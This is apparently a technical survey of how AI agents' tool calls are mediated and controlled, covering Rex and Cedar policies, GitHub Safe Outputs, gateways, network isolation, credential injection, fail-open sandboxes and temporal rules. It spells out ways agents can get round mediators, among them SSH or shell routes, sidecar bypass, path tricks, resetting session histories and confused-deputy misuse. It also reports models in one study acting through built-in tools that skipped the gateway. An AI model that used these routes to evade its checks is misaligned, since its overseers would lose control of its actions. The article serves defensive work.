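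During a session, the worker sends regular signals to keep its claim. If it stops responding, another worker can claim the session. Ordinary build runners work much like this, except that in an agent's session the next command depends on the result of the last one.

The worker applies only a few checks of its own. Its standard tools are bash, which runs shell commands, and five tools for reading, writing, editing and searching files. Anthropic's code for the worker has settings for the list of tools, the working directory, whether file paths are unrestricted, the maximum file size and the permitted idle time, but none for a policy on individual actions. The write and edit tools also block changes to a memory store (a set of notes the agent keeps between sessions) if the customer has attached it as read-only.

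Bash can get around that last check. Anthropic's *Security model* warns that a shell command can change the local copy of a read-only store, although the changes don't reach the original. Tools run with the permissions of the worker's process, so a worker running as an administrator on the full server would delete the log if Claude asked it to.

Anthropic's server decides on each call before the worker runs it. According to Anthropic's *Permission policies*, a customer can have a tool run automatically, have it wait for a person's approval, or have the server evaluate each call. The standard tools, including bash, run automatically unless the customer changes the setting. Tools from MCP servers wait for approval, so that a newly added tool can't run unnoticed.

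With the evaluation setting, called "auto", the server evaluates each call using its arguments, the agent's earlier calls and what the user has asked for, then allows it, refuses it or asks for approval. In Anthropic's example, the server refuses a command that deletes a folder of reports, and the customer's software cannot override the refusal. The server treats only the user's own messages as the user's requests, so a fake maintenance notice in a search result should not count as permission to delete files. But if the customer's software copies text from strangers into those messages, the server treats that text as the user's request too.

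For bash, "each call" means each command that Claude submits. If a command starts a script that deletes 300 files, the server makes one decision and the worker makes none. The worker by itself is therefore closer to an ordinary runner than to a trusted one.

Customers can add the missing checks. They can run the worker in a container with few files and little network access, which limits every tool, including bash. They can also replace the standard tools with custom ones. Anthropic's permission policies don't apply to custom tools, so the customer's program decides whether to run each call. For example, a customer could replace bash with a tool that passes Rhai scripts to Rex. Claude could still investigate the disk, and Cedar would check every operation on the server.

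The setup also determines what is left after a session. If the worker runs tools directly on its machine, files in the working directory remain for the next session. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's guide also describes using a fresh container for each session. The sample script removes the container afterwards but keeps a folder of finished work on the host. Cloudflare's *Run Claude Managed Agents in a sandbox* describes a template that saves a sandbox's state while the session sleeps and shuts the sandbox down when the session ends. A worker that crashes may leave behind its copy of the agent's memory, which the customer has to delete.

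### GitHub Safe Outputs: proposals first, writes later

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent can't push its correction to the company's code, because its job is read-only. Instead, it calls a tool named create_pull_request, which only records the request. After a series of checks, a later job with write permission opens the pull request. GitHub calls this system Safe Outputs.

In GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), the agent's tool call goes to an MCP server in a separate container. The server, which has no access to GitHub's interface, checks the format of each request and adds the request to a file as one line. When the agent finishes, GitHub saves the file as an artifact, which later jobs can download. The job with write permission then reads the requests, checks them against the configured limits, removes suspicious content and carries out what remains.

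The agent's requests are carried out only after it finishes, so it can't get the number of an issue it has asked to create. It refers to the issue by a temporary identifier, which the later job replaces with the real number. This lets the agent propose both an issue about the full disk and a comment that refers to that issue.

The workflow's author sets a maximum for each kind of operation. If the limit is one issue, the agent can create only one, even if prompt injection makes it try to create more. The author also controls where operations apply. By default, a comment goes to the issue or pull request that triggered the workflow, and the agent can choose another only if the author has allowed any target. A preview mode shows what the job would have done. The agent can also report that it lacks a tool or some data instead of looking for a way around the restriction.

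After the agent's job and before any writes, a second AI agent checks the proposals, the code changes and the original instructions for leaked passwords, malicious code and policy violations. According to GitHub, it has no write permission and can only pass or fail the whole set. A fail stops the workflow. The second agent uses the same AI engine as the first with a different prompt, so text that fooled the first might also fool the second. The limits on number and target don't depend on its verdict. Workflow authors can also add conventional scanners, such as one that searches for real credentials.

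GitHub acknowledges that some risk remains. An agent may propose something that looks legitimate and stays within every limit but is wrong for the situation, such as a pull request that switches off all logging to save space. The fixed rules would not catch this, so human reviewers still have to.

The main practical drawback is delay. It hardly matters for a pull request, which waits for a reviewer anyway. It would matter more on the server with the full disk, where an agent that deletes old logs needs to check whether it has freed enough space before deciding what to do next. Under a scheme like Safe Outputs, the agent could check this only in another run.

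### A gateway and a runner that lasts for one job

The fourth design is for changes to infrastructure, such as replacing the server's disk with a larger one. In the InfoQ article, the agent asks a gateway to apply a plan, which is a file listing changes for OpenTofu to make. OpenTofu is a program that creates and modifies infrastructure. The request includes the plan's location, its hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents) and the environment to change.

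The gateway checks the format of the request, adds the agent's identity and the time, and sends everything to Open Policy Agent, a separate policy engine. The sample policy has four conditions. The agent must have access to that environment, the hash must be on a list of registered plans, the file's name must not mark it as a plan that destroys resources, and the time must be within weekday working hours. If any condition fails, the agent gets an error. Otherwise the gateway puts a job in a queue and gives the agent a job number.

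A runner then picks up the job. It creates a new namespace, a separate area within Kubernetes, which is a system that runs containers across many machines. The runner applies the plan, then deletes the namespace even if the job failed.

Discarding the environment prevents one job from affecting the next. If a malicious plan leaves behind an altered program or a stolen key, it should disappear with the environment. This works only if the deletion succeeds. The sample runner ignores an error from its delete command, and the article recommends a separate process that removes expired namespaces.

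Creating an isolated environment from scratch takes time, and the article sets a startup target of under two seconds in development and five in staging. Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project that can run tool calls from Claude Managed Agents, shortens the wait by preparing environments in advance.

The article presents its code as a demonstration and acknowledges gaps. The namespaces separate jobs only loosely and don't restrict the network or the runner's permissions, so the article recommends small virtual machines where jobs need stronger separation. The runner also doesn't compare the files it applies with the plan hash that the policy engine checked, so if someone changes the files after approval, the runner will apply the changed version.

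### The four designs compared

| | Who writes the code that runs | Who owns the policy | When the check happens | What survives the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rex | The agent, in Rhai | The owner of the machine or service | Before each operation | The script's changes and, with the sample SSM document, the script and policy files |
| Claude's self-hosted sandboxes | The agent, as shell commands, unless the customer supplies other tools | The customer, though Anthropic's server applies the rules for each call | Before each tool call | Finished work and changes to memory, plus the working directory if sessions share a machine |
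| GitHub Safe Outputs | GitHub, for the code that performs the writes; the agent supplies text and code changes | The author of the workflow | When the agent makes a request, and again after it finishes | The issues, comments and pull requests, and the file of requests |
| Gateway with short-lived runner | Whoever wrote the registered plan | The team that runs the gateway | Once, before the job enters the queue | The changes to the infrastructure and the logs |

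How detailed the checks must be depends largely on who writes the code. Rex and Claude's worker both run code that the agent has just written, and one command can have hundreds of effects. Rex can follow those effects because it checks each operation, while Claude's worker needs a container or custom tools to limit them. In the other two designs, people wrote and reviewed the code that makes the changes, so checking the agent's request covers most of what will happen, but the agent can do only what someone has prepared for.

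Timing also affects what a check can catch. Rex checks each action just before carrying it out, so it can determine where a link currently leads, but it can't take the script's later actions into account. GitHub's later job has the full list of requests before it carries out any of them, so it can enforce a limit on the total. The gateway's decision can go out of date while a job waits in the queue. If the gateway approves a plan at 4:59 p.m. and the change window closes at 5:00, the runner may well start after the window has closed, because it doesn't check the time again.

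For the company with the full disk, Rex suits investigating the problem and clearing old logs, since the agent can't know in advance which files it will need. The agent can propose the correction to the debugging option as a pull request through Safe Outputs, and a registered plan can enlarge the disk. Claude's worker with its standard tools is safer on a disposable machine with a copy of the logs than on the production server.

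## How is the agent kept from going around the mediator?

Rex would refuse to delete the billing log on the full server. But if the agent's harness runs on the engineer's laptop, still has its ordinary shell tool and can read the engineer's SSH key for the server, the agent could connect over SSH and delete the log with a standard command. Rex would never receive the request, so it couldn't apply its policy.

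A mediator's guarantees cover only actions that must pass through it. If the agent can achieve the same effect another way, the policy is little more than advice. Even a well-meaning model trying to free up disk space may respond to a refusal from Rex by trying the next tool on its list.

### Two tools for the same job

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine and checks an agent's tool calls. Kodathala tested it with two agent runtimes, leaving their built-in shell, file and web tools on. The model carried out the sensitive action through those tools without going through the gateway. The paper doesn't give the number of trials, so the result shows only that the bypass can happen without an attack on the gateway, not how often it does.

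By default, the aiAuthZ gateway only decides whether to permit a call. The runtime carries out the call, so enforcement depends on the runtime. An optional setting makes the gateway forward permitted calls itself, but the built-in tools still work without the gateway.

The obvious remedy is to switch off every tool that overlaps with the gateway's. Kodathala provides a command-line program that scans the configuration files of common runtimes and reports a failure if it finds built-in shell, file or web tools alongside the gateway. In a test, it passed a locked-down configuration and failed one with the built-in tools left on. Kodathala ranks this the weakest of three remedies. It can catch a mistake before the agent starts but doesn't block anything while the agent is running.

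Disabling a tool also requires more than hiding it from the agent. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that when an MCP server shows each agent only the tools it may use, a script can still call the hidden tools if the server accepts those calls.

Finding all the overlaps is hard. In an example from Zhu and Wang, an agent may give someone read access to a code repository. A check covers the dialog box for this, but a command-line program changes the same stored permissions through code that nobody registered with the check. On the full server, the agent might delete the log with a shell command, a file tool, a script it has just written or an SSH login. It might also change how long the server keeps old logs, or delete the whole disk through the cloud provider's interface.

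In Zhu and Wang's solution, the owner writes an inventory of every route by which the agent can cause an effect, and a program verifies that each route goes through a check before the change becomes permanent. Their reference inventory has 60 routes across graphical controls, command lines, APIs, scripts and MCP servers. The program rejected all 24 deliberately faulty versions they gave it. But the guarantee covers only the listed routes, because the program cannot discover one that the owner forgot.

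### A network with one exit

Instead of listing every program, the owner can control where the agent's traffic goes. Kodathala's second remedy puts the agent on a private network whose only exit is the gateway and gives it no access to the host machine's files. A built-in web tool still runs, but it can reach only the gateway. The file restriction matters just as much, because the agent could otherwise delete a local log without using the network.

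A weaker arrangement tells programs to use a proxy through a setting in their environment, but a script can ignore the setting and connect directly. GitHub prevents this by using iptables, Linux's standard rules for handling network packets, to redirect the agent's web traffic to a proxy called Squid. Before launching the agent, the setup program drops its permission to change these rules, so the agent doesn't inherit it.

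Many coding agents are built to run with full access to the machine and fail inside a container. GitHub therefore offers a more permissive mode that makes some of the host's system folders readable and its home and temporary folders writable. The network rules still apply, but home folders often contain saved passwords and keys, so an owner should check what is in them before turning this mode on.

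An agent with a single exit can still reach every destination that the exit permits. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, the guide to a sandbox for agents on its code-hosting platform, includes an optional list of more than 100 domains that developers commonly need. One entry covers storage folders in Amazon's S3 service, where anyone can open an account. GitLab leaves the list off by default and warns that an agent could use these domains to send data out.

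Some routes around the mediator don't use the network. Programs on one Linux machine often communicate through Unix sockets, which look like files, and the program at the other end may have far more permissions than the agent. GitLab's sandbox blocks most of these sockets by default. A setting opens all of them, but GitLab recommends it only in trusted environments.

### What a sidecar does not capture

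Service meshes have used redirection for years, but it doesn't catch all traffic. *Security Best Practices*, from the widely used mesh Istio, explains that Istio's sidecars capture only traffic over TCP, the protocol under most web requests. Traffic over UDP, which name lookups and the newest version of HTTP normally use, passes unchecked. Settings can also exclude particular ports from capture.

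A more serious limit is that, in Istio's standard arrangement, an application and its sidecar run in the same pod, a group of containers that share a network. The application may therefore be able to delete the redirection rules, or stop or replace the sidecar. According to Istio, it isn't safe to rely on the sidecar to capture all traffic. Istio guarantees only that a client cannot bypass another pod's sidecar.

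That promise suits a company's internal services, because each has a sidecar that checks incoming requests. It does little for an agent that calls GitHub or an outside email service, since those services have no sidecar from the company's mesh. The only sidecar on the path is the agent's own, which Istio's promise does not cover.

Istio has a setting that blocks traffic to services the owner hasn't declared, but the project warns that it is a common misconception that this setting can be relied on for security. It recommends an egress gateway, a shared proxy through which traffic leaves the system, together with a Kubernetes network policy that blocks every other way out. If an agent then bypasses its sidecar, the network drops the request. The sidecar can still do the detailed checking, but the rule that prevents the agent from bypassing it has to be somewhere the agent can't change.

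A request that passes through the sidecar can also escape a rule because of how the agent writes it. In Istio's example, a rule blocks the path "/data/secret". A request for "/data//secret" doesn't match the rule, so the sidecar lets it through, but the application treats the two slashes as one and returns the secret. Istio can standardise paths before it checks them. It also recommends rules that list what is allowed, since a mismatch then usually causes an unexpected refusal instead of a leak.

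### Interception in the kernel

*Grimlock* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a design from the games company Roblox, intercepts the agent's traffic in the operating system's kernel. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel when certain events occur, such as an attempt to open a connection. These programs redirect everything that enters or leaves the agent's sandbox to a guard in a separate virtual machine.

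Wu and colleagues chose the kernel because an agent can start new programs and open its own connections. A check inside one program or code library misses those connections, but they all go through the kernel. The eBPF programs can also record which sandbox each connection came from, so the guard doesn't have to rely on the agent to identify itself. None of this requires changing the agent's code.

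The paper presents a design without measurements, so it doesn't establish how well the interception resists attack or how much it slows traffic. An agent with enough rights over the kernel could also unload the programs, so the owner must withhold those rights. Grimlock guards only communication, so the agent could still delete any file its sandbox lets it change.

### Keeping the keys out of reach

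All these measures are meant to block every route to a service. Kodathala's third and strongest remedy is to keep the service's keys away from the agent. If the agent finds an unguarded route to GitHub, it still can't change the company's code without a key. The owner therefore doesn't have to find every route to services that require a key.

According to *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026), most deployments give keys directly to the agent's process through environment variables, local files or sockets. These keys are generally bearer credentials, which work for anyone who has a copy, so an agent that can use such a key can also reveal it. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found keys in shell start-up files, project settings and configuration files that every user could read.

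A company could instead let the agent hold keys and search its output for them. GitHub uses such a search as a backup, scanning a job's files for the exact text of each secret before uploading the files. An encoded copy of a key would not match, so the filter mainly catches accidental leaks.

With credential injection, the agent never has the key. Kodathala's gateway has the agent use a named placeholder instead. To open a pull request with the correction to the debugging option, the agent might send a request like this:

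```
POST https://api.github.com/repos/acme/billing/pulls
Authorization: Bearer PLACEHOLDER_GITHUB_BILLING
```

The mediator first checks whether the policy allows this action. If it does, the mediator replaces the placeholder and sends the request on:

```
POST https://api.github.com/repos/acme/billing/pulls
Authorization: Bearer (the real token)
```

If the agent sent its request containing the placeholder directly to GitHub, GitHub would reject it as having an invalid token. If prompt injection made the agent publish everything in its settings, readers would see the placeholder's name instead of a real token.

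The mediator must tie each token to a destination. Otherwise, the agent could send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the mediator would deliver the real token there. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for how agents should log in to services, trusted software likewise chooses the destination instead of the agent. Replies could also expose the real token to the agent, because some services repeat a request's headers in their error messages.

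### Cloudflare's outbound Workers

Some systems need no placeholder. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) introduced outbound Workers, which are small programs that handle requests leaving a sandbox. In one example, an agent uses a company's private code host. The customer writes a short JavaScript function, called a handler, and links it to that host's name. The process then runs as follows:

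1. A program in the sandbox sends an ordinary request to the code host, with no key.
2. Cloudflare's platform intercepts the request and passes it to the handler, which runs outside the sandbox on the same physical machine.
3. The handler copies the request's headers and adds one with the secret, which it gets from its own settings.
4. The handler sends the completed request to the code host and returns the reply to the sandbox.

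The handler can also choose the key based on which sandbox sent the request, so two agents running the same code can have different permissions. The handler needs no separate key for Cloudflare's own storage service. It adds the sandbox's identifier to the name of each file the agent requests, which limits the agent to its own files.

In the basic example, the handler adds the key to every request for that host, so if the key permits deleting a repository, the agent can delete one. The customer has to write the restrictions. Cloudflare gives a separate example that logs and refuses everything except GET requests, which normally only read. That rule would stop the agent from pushing a correction, and it would also break most downloads, because Git uses POST requests for both. The handler would need to tell pushes from downloads by the URL.

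Handlers can also change during a session. An agent often needs to download public software libraries when it starts but not afterwards. Cloudflare suggests opening the network for those downloads, then closing it before the agent does the rest of its work.

Injection doesn't protect local files or stop the agent from sending data to an attacker's server, which would accept it without any of the company's keys. A network restriction has to cover both gaps. The keys are also exposed if the mediator that holds them is compromised.

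### Tokens that expire and keys that sign

Short-lived tokens are a common alternative. The sandbox gets an identity token, a signed statement of which agent is running in it, and exchanges it for a short-lived access token. A stolen access token soon becomes useless, and the platform can cancel the identity token when the job ends. But Cloudflare notes that many services don't accept identity tokens, so the platform has to build its own exchange for each of those services.

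An agent can also do a lot before its token expires. At 200 calls a minute, it can make 2,000 calls with a token that lasts ten minutes. Expiry therefore protects better against someone who finds an old token in a log than against an agent that is misbehaving now.

Tying a token to one connection makes it harder to use if stolen. In Wu and colleagues' design, the guards issue a token for a limited set of permissions on one encrypted connection, and the receiving guard rejects it on any other. This requires a guard at each end, so it suits communication between a company's own agents better than calls to an outside service.

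Another option is to replace the token with a signature. *Agent Authenticator* adapts the passkeys that people use to log in to websites. A passkey's private key stays in secure hardware, which signs a fresh challenge at each login, so there is no reusable secret to copy. The proposal gives the agent a separate key for each service. A person signs a mandate that limits what the agent may do with its keys, and particular actions can require the person's approval.

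Signing also suits SSH, because an SSH client proves it has the private key by signing data from the connection, so a mediator can't just insert the key as text. Jin and colleagues have a broker, a trusted program on the same machine, carry out SSH actions for the agent. The agent gets permission for certain actions and cannot pass it on. Jin and colleagues built a prototype and set out a plan for testing it against prompt injection and misuse of SSH.

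### The confused deputy

An agent that cannot read a key can still have the mediator use it. In *Caging the Agents*, a sidecar holds the keys for the model provider, GitHub and other services, and the agent sends its requests to a local address. An attacker who takes over the agent can reach that address but not the keys, so they can't use the keys later from another machine. They can still send requests through the sidecar for as long as they control the agent.

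GitHub's warning about its API proxy concerns the same limitation. The sidecar in *Caging the Agents* restricts the rate, size and destination of requests. These restrictions would slow the theft of a large database, but they wouldn't prevent the deletion of a repository, which takes only one small request to an approved destination.

The mediator has become a confused deputy. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which Wu and colleagues cite as the source of the problem. Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates code) that had permission to write usage statistics to a protected folder, which also held the company's billing records. Users could choose where the compiler wrote its debugging output, and one named the billing file. The user had no right to change that file but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write, which destroyed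 the billing records.

The same mistake can happen with a sidecar that holds the company's GitHub token. Suppose the agent reads a line in a web server's log containing an instruction to post the billing application's settings in a public issue. Each component then works as designed: the agent writes the request, the sidecar adds the token, and GitHub accepts the request as the company's, although nobody at the company asked for the post.

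Hiding the key and deciding when to use it are separate jobs. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), an analysis of how agents leak keys, concludes that a credible defence needs both. If the mediator holds the key but approves every request, the key is protected, but the agent can still do anything the key allows.

Kodathala's gateway ties each tool call to a recent message that the user signed, so a stranger in a shared chat can't gain the owner's permissions by claiming to be the owner. But if injected text reaches an agent working for the owner, the resulting calls have the owner's permissions. Kodathala acknowledges that only the limits on arguments and the number of calls apply in that case.

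Another approach is to use capabilities, which Hardy mentions in the subtitle "or why capabilities might have been invented". A capability is a permission that names a particular resource, and the caller must present it with the request. If the compiler had needed the user's own capability for the output file, the user could not have made it write to the billing records. Jin and colleagues apply the idea to agents by issuing narrow permissions for actions instead of keys. In the disk case, the agent would get permission to open a pull request in the billing repository, and could not use that permission to post a public issue. It could still put the settings into the pull request, so someone has to check the contents as well.

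### When the mediator does not start

A mediator can also fail open, which means that when it stops working, the agent's actions continue unchecked. Failing closed, which blocks the actions instead, is safer, but a company that needs the agent at all hours may be tempted to let the mediator fail open.

GitLab runs agents' jobs, which it calls flows, on its ordinary build runners. Inside each job, Anthropic Sandbox Runtime (SRT) checks network requests against a list of domains, blocks access to the folder that contains SSH keys and limits where the flow can write. SRT must be in the job's container image, and the job needs permission to create the separate system views that SRT depends on. If either condition isn't met, GitLab fails open by default and runs the flow without the sandbox.

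Where a sandbox isn't possible, GitLab runs the flow without one so that it keeps working. The job's log contains a warning, but the administrator's network rules no longer apply, and the flow can reach anything the runner can reach. In a guide to testing the sandbox, GitLab warns that "a flow can run fine and still be unprotected", and anyone who doesn't read the log will see no sign of the problem.

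GitLab 19.6 added a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". When it is on, the job fails if SRT is missing or can't create the sandbox. The owner of a top-level group can turn it on for every project in the group, and a project's configuration file cannot turn it off.

GitLab documents a remaining weakness in the setting, which looks for a command named "srt" inside the job. A project that supplies its own container image or set-up script controls which program has that name, so GitLab can't guarantee isolation there. The set-up script also runs before the protection begins and, according to GitLab's *security considerations*, has the access tokens of whoever started the flow. Someone who can edit the project's configuration can therefore affect what runs under a colleague's identity.

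The underlying problem is that GitLab adds its sandbox to a job that already has a working network connection, so the job stays connected if the sandbox is missing. By contrast, an agent on a private network whose only exit is the proxy has no connection if the proxy stops. GitLab recommends a similar restriction as a backstop, using a firewall on the runner's machine or a Kubernetes network policy, neither of which depends on the job's contents.

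GitLab's separate system for tool permissions handles errors more strictly. According to *Agent tool governance*, the agent gets no tools if the service persistently fails to work out the rules. But a tool without a rule defaults to "Always Allow", so an owner who wants to restrict a tool has to write a rule for it.

### Tests an operator can run

An operator can test most of these arrangements in an afternoon. The tests should run from the agent's environment, using the same account and image, because a test from an administrator's computer takes a different route. They should use harmless targets, such as a spare server and an empty marker file.

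| Test | Method | Result to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call | Ignore the proxy settings and contact a spare server outside the network, by name and by numeric address, over both TCP and UDP | Nothing reaches the server |
| Another tool | Forbid the deletion of a marker file, then try to delete it with every tool the agent has | The file remains, and the mediator's log has every attempt routed through it |
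| Missing key | Search the environment for keys, then send the placeholder directly to the service | The search finds no working key, and the service rejects the placeholder |
| Borrowed key | Run a small script beside the agent that asks the proxy for something outside the task | The mediator refuses |
| Mediator switched off | Stop the mediator, then repeat a call that it normally allows | The call fails |
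| Mediator absent from the start | Start a job from an image that doesn't contain the mediator | The job doesn't run, or it has no network access |

For the direct call, the operator should check the spare server's log as well as the error in the sandbox. A UDP message may get no reply even if it arrived, so a timeout in the sandbox doesn't prove that the network blocked it.

The operator should pair each test call that should be refused with one that should succeed. Otherwise, a broken network could make the mediator appear to work, because every forbidden call would fail. Istio recommends both kinds of test for its rules on addresses. It also warns that a change to a network policy may not affect connections that are already open, so when the operator tests the call with the mediator switched off, they should try it on both an old connection and a new one.

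On GitLab, an operator can check whether the sandbox works in a custom image by running "srt ls" inside that image. GitLab also suggests running a test flow that prints evidence of what it could reach. Old job logs are worth searching for the warning about a missing sandbox, because each warning means a flow ran without protection.

Kodathala recommends running the configuration check automatically whenever the software changes, instead of once at installation. An update to the harness can add a built-in tool, which may give the agent a new way around the mediator.

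## How are the rules written, and who has the last word?

Suppose the engineer now asks the agent to free space by deleting old logs. If Rex controls every route to those files, what the agent can delete depends on the policy. Someone has to turn "old logs, but nothing we need for the investigation" into rules that a program can apply.

### A Cedar policy line by line

Cedar is an open-source policy language from AWS, and Rex is one of several mediators that use it. A policy for the old logs might look like this:

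```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"disk-helper",
  action == Action::"delete",
  resource in Folder::"/var/log/billing"
)
when { resource.compressed && resource.ageInDays > 30 };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"delete",
  resource
)
when { resource.evidence };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, in this case one named agent. The action is the operation, and the resource is what the operation would affect, here any file in the billing application's log folder. The "when" line adds the condition that the file must be compressed and more than 30 days old. In the second rule, "principal" and "resource" stand alone, so the rule covers every caller and every file. It forbids deleting anything with an evidence label. A request also carries a context, which holds other facts that conditions can use, such as the time.

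According to Cedar's documentation, the engine evaluates every rule and then combines the results. It allows a request only if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. The agent can therefore delete a compressed log from two months ago, unless that log has an evidence label. It can't delete last night's 90 gigabytes, because no rule permits it. AWS has proved that Cedar's engine denies by default, that forbid overrides permit, and that the order of the rules makes no difference. Several people can therefore maintain one policy without anyone being able to cancel a forbid rule by adding a permit.

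Cedar skips any rule whose condition produces an error, which can disable a prohibition. If a log has no evidence field, the forbid rule produces an error and is skipped, but the permit rule still applies, so the agent can delete the file. Cedar's designers decided against denying every request when any rule fails, because one faulty rule added to a hundred good ones could then stop an application. Cedar reports the errors along with its decision, and a mediator that has to fail closed should refuse the action whenever there are any. The owner can also put "resource.evidence == false" in the permit rule, so that a missing field disables the permission instead of the prohibition.

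The source of each value a rule checks also matters. In AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a sample rule gives bulk discounts to platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a signed token that the model can't alter, but the model supplies the quantity in its tool call. Letting the model supply the quantity is safe if the shop ships and charges for that same quantity. Letting the agent supply the age of a log would not be safe, so the runner should get it from the file system.

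### How Open Policy Agent differs

Open Policy Agent (OPA), the engine behind the InfoQ gateway, has no built-in principal, action or resource. A program sends it any structured data, and it evaluates rules in a language called Rego. The log policy could look like this:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
  input.agent == "disk-helper"
  input.action == "delete"
  input.file.folder == "/var/log/billing"
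  input.file.compressed
  input.file.ageInDays > 30
  input.file.evidence == false
}
```

Every line inside the braces must be true for the rule to allow a request. A second "allow" rule would add another way to get permission, and OPA has no built-in "forbid" that overrides both, so the author has to write each exception into the rules. The author must also declare the default, as the top line does here. Without that line, a request that matches nothing gets the result "undefined", which the program that called OPA has to treat as a denial.

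Open Policy Agent (OPA) can return more than a yes or no. Its documentation has an example that returns a message for each server that breaks a rule. A mediator could use the same feature to get a list of the fields an agent may receive. Cedar's fixed form is more restrictive but makes the rules easier to analyze automatically.

### Rules that depend on history

Cedar evaluates one request at a time. Brooker describes a policy that caps a refund at the purchase price and allows only one refund per order. A company with that policy can calculate the most it could lose on refunds, whatever an attacker puts in a prompt. But the sample Cedar rule in the same post checks only who is calling and whether the refund is under $500. Under that rule alone, an agent could refund $499 on the same order ten times. To enforce one refund per order, the mediator needs a record of earlier refunds.

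AWS released Dogwood in August 2026 for rules like this. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Dogwood adds a "when temporal" clause to Cedar. Dogwood's interpreter checks the clause against the history of events and adds the result to the request's context. Cedar then decides as usual.

AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives the syntax for AgentCore, the company's service for running agents behind a gateway. With shortened names, Strands Box's rules on web requests after a read of customer data and on Slack messages would look roughly like this:

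```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"HttpRequest", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
    Action::"ReadCustomerFile"::request{ eventResource: resource }
};

forbid (principal, action == Action::"PostToSlack", resource)
when temporal {
  exists (n: Long).
    (count for (t: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 10m
        (Action::"PostToSlack"::request{ eventResource: resource }
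          && tp(t)))) == n
    && n > 3
};
```

"Formerly within" looks for a matching event in the period before the request. The Slack rule counts such events, including the current one, so it allows three messages and refuses the fourth. AgentCore rules can cover at most 24 hours, so an agent that still has the customer data in its conversation the next day could send it then.

The word "request" in these rules matters because AgentCore logs a request event for each authorised call and a response event when the tool succeeds. InfoQ repeats AWS's example of an agent that starts three $2,000 transfers at the same time under a $5,000 limit. If the rule adds up responses, the total is still zero when each request arrives, and all three go through. If it adds up requests, the engine refuses the third.

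A rule that requires a prerequisite should usually match responses, because a request for approval doesn't show that approval was granted. A rule that enforces a pause between transfers also has to match responses. If it matched requests, it would treat each new request as the previous transfer and never allow a transfer.

### Why the rules need one trusted record

If Strands Box's Python interpreter and network gateway kept separate histories, a script could read the customer folder without the read appearing in the gateway's history, so the rule on web requests would never apply. Checkpoints that share a history must also use the same name for the same action.

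The agent also must not be able to choose which record applies. AgentCore keeps a history for each session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a caller can restart a count by starting a new session. Similarly, an agent that controls the identifier could read customer data in one session and send it in the next. The owner should use a program outside the agent to set the identifier.

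Updating the rules can erase the history too. When an owner adds or changes a history rule, AgentCore ends the open sessions that use such rules, and the next session starts with an empty record. If the agent's conversation continues, it still contains the customer data, but the mediator has no record that the agent read it. The owner should restart the agent along with the session.

According to InfoQ, the record also needs trustworthy timestamps, proof of where each event came from, durable storage and strict separation between customers. It needs a limit on how long the owner keeps it too, because a history of tool calls itself contains sensitive data.

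### An owner's ceiling on every agent

A company's issue tracker, such as Jira, holds reports from many teams. Whoever is responsible for that data will want limits on every agent, and the builder of the disk agent may want tighter limits on that one. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to combine the two sets of rules. Its design, Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), puts a mediator between the agent and the service and uses Cedar for the basic decision.

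Each service has a connector that translates the agent's request into a typed call, a record with fixed fields for the agent, the action, the resource, the arguments, and trusted outside facts such as the time. The platform fills in the agent's identity, because an agent that did this itself could leave its name out and avoid the rules written for it.

The mediator then chooses one of three outcomes:

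- Deny: the call ends there.
- Defer: the mediator holds the call and sends nothing to the service until someone outside the agent decides. If nobody decides in time, it denies the call. In one sample policy, a change to a top-priority issue waits up to an hour for the on-call lead, whose approval must cover exactly the call on hold.
- Permit: the call goes to the service, possibly in a narrower form, and the mediator filters the reply.

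Every call starts as denied, and only the owner's rules can make it eligible to proceed. After that, either party's rules can tighten the result. Simplified, the parts combine as follows:

```
outcome = stricter of (owner's, agent's), where deny < defer < permit
query   = request's query AND owner's condition AND agent's condition
limit   = smallest of (request's, owner's, agent's)
records = those that pass the owner's filter AND the agent's filter
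fields  = owner's allowed fields ∩ agent's allowed fields
```

It follows that the agent's rules can't widen access. The stricter of two outcomes is never looser than the owner's. A query with an extra condition matches only things that the original query matched. The smallest limit can't exceed the owner's, and the fields common to two lists are all on the owner's list. If S stands for the owner's policy, A for the agent's, and T for the set of exchanges that a combination allows, then

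T(S, A) ⊆ T(S).

The service also won't carry out a call that the mediator's credential doesn't cover. The mediator can apply the rules in any order, because order doesn't change the result of "and", "smallest" or ∩.

The proof doesn't cover pairs of masks where neither reveals strictly less than the other. For example, one rule may hide all of an email address except its first letter, while another hides all except the domain. Millstone and colleagues apply such masks in a fixed order and claim only that the result is repeatable. The bound also applies to each call separately, so an agent may still infer a hidden fact by comparing several permitted answers.

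The mediator can safely remove a forbidden field from an update only if the service leaves missing fields unchanged. If the service resets missing fields, the narrowed request would make a change nobody asked for. OBPE requires the mediator to deny such a call.

### One Jira query from start to finish

Suppose the disk agent searches Jira for earlier reports of the problem. It requests all fields for up to 500 issues that mention a full disk or have the highest priority. This example adapts one by Millstone and colleagues to the disk case.

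| | Agent's request | Owner's rules | Agent's rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | text ~ "disk full" OR priority = Highest | No extra condition | project = BILLING | (text ~ "disk full" OR priority = Highest) AND project = BILLING |
| Limit | 500 | None | 100 | 100 |
| Fields | All | Title, status, description, assignee | Title, status, description, comments | Title, status, description |

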